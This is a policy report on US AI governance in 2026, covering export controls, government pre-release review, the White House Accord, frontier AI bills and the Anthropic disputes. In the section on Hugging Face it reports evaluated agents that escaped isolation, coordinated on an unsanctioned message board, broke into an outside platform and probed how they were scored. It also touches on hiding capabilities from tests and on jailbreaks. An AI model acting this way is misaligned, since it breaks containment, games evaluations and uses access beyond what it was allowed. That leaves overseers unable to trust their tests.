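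In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, among China's largest, has computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on the Huawei buildings from satellite images, used them to work out how much power the chips inside could use, and inferred the type of chips from Huawei's sales.

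Suppose the largest site in the world triples its capacity every year. If Horinger has a fraction *r* of today's record, the record was at Horinger's level *t* years ago, where 3ᵗ = 1/*r*. Solving for *t* gives:

*t* = ln(1/*r*) / ln 3 = ln(1/0.07) / ln 3 ≈ 2.4 years

The assumed tripling is close to the recent trend. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the lag would be 2.2 years. The record in August 2024 was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what Horinger has now.

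Horinger's capacity is less certain. Cottier and Bye are 90% confident that it is between 36,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to a lag of 3.1 to 1.9 years. The lag may also grow. In its directory entry *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI expects the world record to be about 3.7 million by then, which would make the lag 3 years.

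The calculation compares two sites rather than the two countries as a whole. Epoch AI's list includes a larger Chinese data centre, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Using it instead would cut the lag to 1.9 years. A company can also train a model across several sites or rent chips abroad. If the total compute of both countries tripled every year, Wang's ratio of seven to one would mean a lag of 1.8 years, and Parrack's ratio of nine to one would mean a lag of 2 years.

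The controls caused only part of the lag. Chan points out that Chinese laboratories also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Estimating how much of the lag the controls cause therefore requires comparing the gap with and without them.

IFP estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China if China received no American chips, legally or illegally. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a weaker version of its Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall to less than 4. Assuming again that compute triples every year, a ratio of 31 puts China 3.1 years behind, and a ratio of 4 puts it 1.3 years behind. Compared with allowing B30A sales, perfect controls would add almost two years to China's lag, but real controls add less because smugglers get around them.

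### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than two years. Wang puts the gap at six to nine months, and Chan told Congress in April 2026 that it was several months or more.

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability because their methods improve. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year while a Chinese laboratory's compute triples, the laboratory's effective compute grows ninefold a year. With 7% as much compute as an American laboratory, it would then lag by ln(1/0.07) / ln 9, or 1.2 years. Chinese laboratories shorten the lag further by learning from American publications and from the answers of American models. They also use smuggled and rented chips, which a comparison of two data centres leaves out.

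The lag measures only how good the best Chinese models are, so a short lag does not show that the controls have failed. Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, so China could publish a model as good as America's and still get much less work out of it. Parrack argues that the number of copies will matter more as AI improves, since a country with nine times the compute could put nine times as many AI researchers to work on the next model and nine times as many AI workers into its economy or armed forces.

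An American lead in compute may be less useful if American companies compete while China combines its resources. If the United States had nine times China's compute but split it evenly among five companies, each company would have only 1.8 times as much as a Chinese project that used all of China's chips.

### What the controls cost

The controls cost Nvidia sales in China. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon a home market without their strongest competitor, which subsidies could never do. So far Nvidia has borne the loss easily. In the quarter of 2025 when it sold no H20s in China, its revenue from data centre chips was still 50% higher than a year earlier. While chips are scarce, other customers will buy most of what China can't, but the cost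 to Nvidia will rise if supply catches up with demand.

The controls also encourage Chinese chipmaking. AI chips need good software, which engineers improve by fixing the problems that demanding users find. Nvidia has had such users for years, and according to Epoch AI, the controls could give Huawei the same advantage by pushing Chinese AI companies to use its chips. The effect has been limited so far. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

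Huawei's output doesn't support a claim one of its executives made in 2025, that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. The company's newest chips do come close to Nvidia's on one measure, memory speed per dollar, which matters more for running models than for training them. Epoch AI compared a Huawei chip, which it expects to cost about $20,000, with a $40,000 Nvidia chip that has twice the memory speed.

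The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave private Chinese companies a reason to want one too. The US government probably made matters worse by reversing its decisions on the H20 and H200, which showed Chinese buyers that they couldn't depend on American supplies while still offering them American chips.

Retaliation is a more immediate drawback. The day after BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, to the United States. In October 2025, soon after BIS extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced strict licensing for rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets for cars and missiles. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, which showed that China could make Washington back down. Stuttaford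 (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomes the new rule on remote access but asks whether Beijing will retaliate again.

The controls also place some burden on other countries. CNAS (2025) warned that countries worried about relying on American technology might look for compute elsewhere, and that China could eventually offer them a supply chain outside American control. Huawei can hardly meet demand within China, so it has few chips to export now, but it may have many more by the early 2030s.

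### Why the date of human-level AI matters

The controls will be most valuable if human-level AI arrives before China can replace the chips it is missing. Epoch AI expects Chinese companies not to have their own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output in 2028 would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If it also used ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. If human-level AI arrived in 2028, the United States could run far more of it than China could.

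Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. This would be far less than Nvidia's output that year, but at least half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, China may by then have its own supply of advanced chips, and the United States will have given up years of sales for a lead it no longer has. The controls would still have delayed some military and hacking uses of weaker AI.

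Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls cost the United States 1 a year and that China needs five years to replace the chips. Suppose also that the lead is worth 20 if human-level AI arrives within those five years and nothing if it arrives later. The controls are then worth their total cost of 5 if the chance of arrival within five years is above 25%. Legg's even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 would justify them. The answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which imply about a 20% chance of its more demanding milestone by 2039, would not, unless the lead is worth more than 20. If the lead were worth 100, a 5% chance would be enough.

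The value of the lead also depends on how the United States uses it. Parrack argues that the country has enough compute to slow down its most advanced work while it tests its systems and still stay ahead of China. A government worried about losing control of AI could therefore support export controls even if it doubted that being first brings a lasting advantage. If American companies use the lead only to move faster, the controls give their government no extra time to prepare.

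## American government review of models before release

A lead over China gives the American government time to test new models, provided it has a way to test them. President Trump's administration began by opposing AI regulation. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and his administration later opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards institute see their major new models before and after release. But their agreements did not cover other developers or provide for telling the public about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

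### How Mythos changed the policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company held it back from general release. Such a model can find weaknesses in a bank's software that the bank could repair or a thief could exploit, so it matters who gets the model first. The administration saw regulation mainly as a burden on industry, but it now had a national security reason to examine new models early.

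Mythos also influenced Congress. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually joined him, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her.

In May the administration shelved an order on early government access to powerful models because of concern about competition with China. A draft would have given the government up to 90 days with each model. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows 30 days.

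### What the order provides

The order's opening section promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the review it creates is voluntary. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. A company asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
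2. Officials measure the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model before everyone else.

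The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. In that time, hospitals, banks and utilities could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to confirm software weaknesses, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

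The benchmark covers only hacking, so the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological virus, or to do the work of an AI researcher, would not bring a model under review. This may matter little at first for general-purpose models, since those best at biology or research are often good at programming too, but a specialised biology model could easily escape review.

The Congressional Research Service identifies other ways the review could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find a danger. The government would also collect sensitive details about many powerful models, making its computers a more attractive target for spies.

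Section 3 of the order ends by saying that it gives no power to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer governs only how that section is interpreted, so officials can still use other laws. In June, the administration used an export order to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

### The unpublished framework

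Officials had until 1 August to turn these steps into a working framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Ten weeks later the administration still had not published it. *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), lists unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments.

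Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning companies need approval in practice although no law requires it. The treatment of Anthropic helps explain why a company might feel it has little choice. The government is also a valuable customer, and on 5 June Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer that wants to sell to those agencies has good reason to accept an invitation from the NSA. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said a Senate bill requiring approval before release would formalise what the administration already does.

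Officials have good reasons to keep the test itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them, and hackers could learn which attacks worry the government most. A published threshold might also tempt companies to stay just below it, as Nvidia did with its chips under the export limits. This would be good if companies made their models worse at hacking, but not if they only hid the ability.

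The government could publish who decides, how long a decision takes and how a company can appeal, even if it has good reason to keep the details of its tests secret. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials treat a friendly company better than a critical one, and a company has less to cite if it challenges a decision in court. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI results entirely on trust in institutions, without evidence they can verify. The same standard could apply to the government's reviews.

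### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The danger officials were preparing for arose while they were writing the framework. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

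METR's findings are a problem for anyone who relies on tests, because agents that try to find out how evaluators grade them may score well only because they succeeded. Communication between agents creates another problem. Suppose each agent, working independently, has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment. Testers who run one agent 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing an escape. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one finds a way out is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and that agent can then tell the others. A model could therefore appear safe on a benchmark that tests agents one at a time even though a large team of its copies is not.

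In later incidents, OpenAI's models also compromised institutions in several parts of the world, and an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

In July, before the investigation was finished, lawmakers from both parties responded by introducing a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The power might be hard to use, since participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown.

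In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Containment would have been more useful than review before release when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so a reviewer who received the model weeks before its release could only have found out afterwards.

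On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's leaders (ARI, 2026). The coalition asked for binding standards written by the government and for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. It also accused AI companies of not being fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

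### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a promise he chose instead of a law, with the heads of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories.

In the one-page accord, each company promises to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, put technical safety controls in place and have an independent board committee check that it complies. The accord also refers vaguely to possible future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof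 that the companies had accepted responsibility.

Security journalists described the accord as a voluntary pledge (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that breaks it faces no penalty (Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), whereas officials in Europe can now fine the developers of general-purpose models.

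The lack of penalties matters because careful testing takes time. Abraham and colleagues model the race between countries as a game in which each side gains by hurrying, whatever the other does, and a promise alone doesn't change that. The same is true of companies. The accord may still help a little. A company that publicly promised to hire an auditor will be embarrassed if it has none, and its directors may find the promise useful when they want to delay a release.

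In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, notes that the accord encourages the companies to meet regularly and set standards. He expects the government to let them form a self-regulatory organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. But he warns that nobody will trust six companies to define safety and judge themselves by their own definition. He would bring in a national laboratory to represent national security concerns, along with hospitals and banks that use AI, public-interest groups and allied governments.

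Wider membership would give the organisation more legitimacy but not much more power. Most American brokers have to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, so it can discipline them by threatening expulsion. An AI company could leave a voluntary organisation and continue selling its models. Congress would have to make membership compulsory to give AI standards the same force.

### The Super Intelligence Force

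The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given the job of following up the accord. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA. The task force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

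To inform that decision, it is commissioning a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". These topics go well beyond the hacking abilities that the June order covers. The October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice-chairs, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Such threats can discourage companies from reporting incidents, which often nobody else knows about. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. The task force could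 offer similar protection to companies that report promptly, and threaten only those that hide incidents.

On 3 December the task force and the companies put dates on the accord. The terms come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form its internal monitoring team |
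| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the agreement as a "nonbinding accord", and the deadlines do not make it binding. A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the audit itself has no deadline. The auditor will presumably depend on the company for payment and access.

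Auditors also lack some of the methods they need to assess severe AI risks, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Accountants, by contrast, can check a company's books against rules that developed over generations. The deadline is still useful, because an auditor who starts in January can at least check whether a company follows its own rules, keeps good records of incidents and lets its safety staff raise objections. Those checks might have mattered at OpenAI, if its executives did ignore warnings.

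### Three bills in Congress

Congress has moved more slowly. By mid-September House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor of the House (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. In other respects they are quite different:

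| | MONITOR | FRONTIER | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | Developer needs approval | No binding federal safety standards | Model must meet government safety standards |

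Schiff introduced MONITOR on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Licensing would make the government's decisions easier to see and challenge than they are under the unpublished framework, but every release would have to wait for an official's approval. If the office had too few testers, safe models would be delayed along with dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act began as the bill that Trahan negotiated with Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised version. The July version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A data centre the size of Huawei's at Horinger could perform that many operations in about five weeks if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed.

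The FRONTIER Act would have required every frontier developer to publish information about its models and report incidents (within 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*). Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The sponsors argued that these thresholds would spare smaller firms unnecessary paperwork (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

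A threshold based on training operations is easy to check but goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take one twenty-seventh of that in three years. It would be just as dangerous but would no longer count as a frontier model. A regulator would have to lower the threshold regularly or add a test of what models can do.

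Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strictest of the three bills. The outline its sponsors published on 19 November includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A company in Hugging Face's position might then not have to prove that the developer had been careless, which would give developers a financial reason to contain their agents.

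Government evaluators inside a company could see problems earlier than outsiders who receive a finished model. American nuclear plants already have resident government inspectors. But inspectors who work beside the same people every day may become too sympathetic to them, and companies can lure away the best ones with much higher salaries. Rotating inspectors between companies would help with the first problem, but more people would then know several companies' secrets.

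SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities, or the resources used to develop them, may grow. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues believe would let it effectively ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had directly addressed the pace of development.

The effect of a limit would depend heavily on whether it applied to training compute or to capabilities. Suppose CAISI allowed a company to double its training compute each year. If better methods also tripled what the company could do with a given amount of compute over that year, its effective compute would grow sixfold. A limit on capabilities would avoid that problem, but CAISI would need measurements good enough to defend in court, and companies could argue for months about whether a model had exceeded the limit.

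The commerce secretary would get SAFE's emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, its main provisions would apply from the start of 2029, after the date by which Legg thinks minimal AGI has an even chance of arriving. The bill's sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text, and it will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

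A federal law could also leave the government with less power than it has now. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The administration currently relies on informal pressure and broad existing powers, and a court might decide that a law with detailed conditions had replaced some of those powers.

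### Speed and the cost of delay

The voluntary system's main advantage is speed. Officials had a framework two months after the order because the NSA and the Commerce Department already employed people who could test models. A law with new rules and a new regulator would take years if SAFE's timetable is typical. The disadvantage of a voluntary framework is that a president can abandon it in a day, which gives companies less reason to invest in complying with it.

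A 30-day review before release costs an American company a month of sales and feedback from users, but little research time, because the company can build its next model while officials examine the finished one. A company that finishes a model every three months can still release one every three months, each a month later. In September Zhipu's open model was about five months behind Mythos Preview in hacking. If the American developer stopped work during a review, 30 days would use up a fifth of that lead and 90 days three-fifths.

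Voluntary review is most likely to hurt companies that take part while a rival doesn't. A compulsory review would at least treat all American developers alike, and a competitive company might accept that as an argument for licensing. But a compulsory review would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a similar model while an American one was being reviewed.

Each extra day of review also helps defenders less than the day before. Suppose that operators with early access to a model find and repair 2% of the remaining serious weaknesses each day. They will have repaired 45% after 30 days, 70% after 60 and 84% after 90, so the first month achieves more than the next two combined. On these invented numbers, cutting the review from 90 days to 30 is a reasonable compromise for an ordinary model, as long as officials can ask for more time when they find something alarming. Operators of old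 hospital equipment or power stations may repair weaknesses much more slowly, in which case a month would help them little.

### Models that companies use only internally

This delay doesn't affect a company that never releases its model. The company can still use the model to write code, find security weaknesses and do AI research, and under the June order the government asks for access only before a release to trusted partners. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticizes an earlier bill because, without a duty to disclose, the government can't be confident it knows what companies are creating before they deploy it publicly.

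The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes a discovery announced in December. While testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first. They have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods, though they see no immediate threat to the public. After the disclosures, the NSA urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, according to Hashim and colleagues.

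The companies behaved responsibly and gave the government a warning it could use, but the warning was voluntary. Another developer might find the same weaknesses and keep quiet, either to exploit them or to keep officials from looking at its unreleased models. Conner's question about foreign governments also matters here because allies use much of the same cryptography. The US government briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency in this case, but allies can't count on hearing about every discovery.

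Internal use matters even more if AI systems begin to do most AI research. Kokotajlo thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. A company could then go through several generations of models before releasing one. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to find ways to pace automated AI development. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. This monitoring is inexpensive and would not delay anyone, but it would not let CAISI stop anything.

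SAFE would go further and have government evaluators test models before companies use them internally. Deciding when internal use begins is difficult because developers constantly run unfinished versions of a model while they train it, and no office could test them all. CAISI could copy the rules that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national project, which require a test after each set increase in effective compute and whenever a model shows an ability on a fixed list. It could also require a test before a company lets a model change its training code or run experiments without human approval. These rules would leave most everyday uses alone and let testers concentrate on the models most likely to speed up AI research or escape control.

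## American pressure on Anthropic: export orders and the supply-chain designation

No federal law gives the American government clear power to stop a company from releasing or using a dangerous AI model. In 2026 the Trump administration twice used older laws against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain after a dispute over military uses of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June the Commerce Department applied export law to two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone.

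### The June export order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, shortly after it released the models. He told the company not to give foreign nationals access to them without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy of the letter that Bloomberg obtained. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. It was hard to tell foreign users from American ones, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night.

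Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce's export bureau, BIS, tell a company in a private "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but that an order covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

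Export law also treats giving controlled technical knowledge to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". That makes sense for blueprints, because the foreigner can take the knowledge home, but someone who asks Fable to summarise a contract learns nothing about how to build Fable. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The dispute ended before a court could decide the question.

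Anthropic said the government was worried about reported "jailbreaks", methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company called these weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. Even if both claims are true, the order could still be reasonable, because a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is better at hacking. But Commerce never published its reasons, and some observers suspected that the administration was singling Anthropic out because of the Pentagon dispute. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

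Lutnick restored access in two stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to named organisations, after the company promised to work with the government on standards and future releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, meant for organisations that defend networks. Earlier that month, about 200 firms, including Apple and Microsoft, had access to Mythos, Fortune (2026) reported. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to take further steps against the misuse of Fable's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

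The order worked within hours, faster than almost any other policy would, but similar orders would be a poor way to stop human-level AI in an emergency because Lutnick restricted only foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's citizenship, American criminals could have kept using Fable. A company could also keep running a dangerous model internally if only American employees had access to it.

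On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

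### The quarrel over military uses

The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for some purposes it prohibited for other customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

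In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

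Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Read literally, this would have barred military contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

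Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It rested mainly on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary who later became a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

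Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Effect | Excludes a supplier from national security systems | Excludes a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts |
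| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

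In August Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it posed a greater risk. The same restrictions had been in force for two years, and no official had called them a security risk. The penalties came a day after Amodei's public statement. Lin also found that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott Anthropic, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond first. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

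The government also changed its account of the danger. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. That danger is real, because testers can easily miss behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government therefore had to argue that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

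The D.C. Circuit majority took a broader view of risk in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority read "manipulate" to mean controlling a product skilfully, whether or not the motive is bad. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the court therefore looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against people who subvert systems by deception.

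The two courts also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that the dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a contractor a question, and that Amodei had assured the Pentagon the company had no objection. She also examined Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

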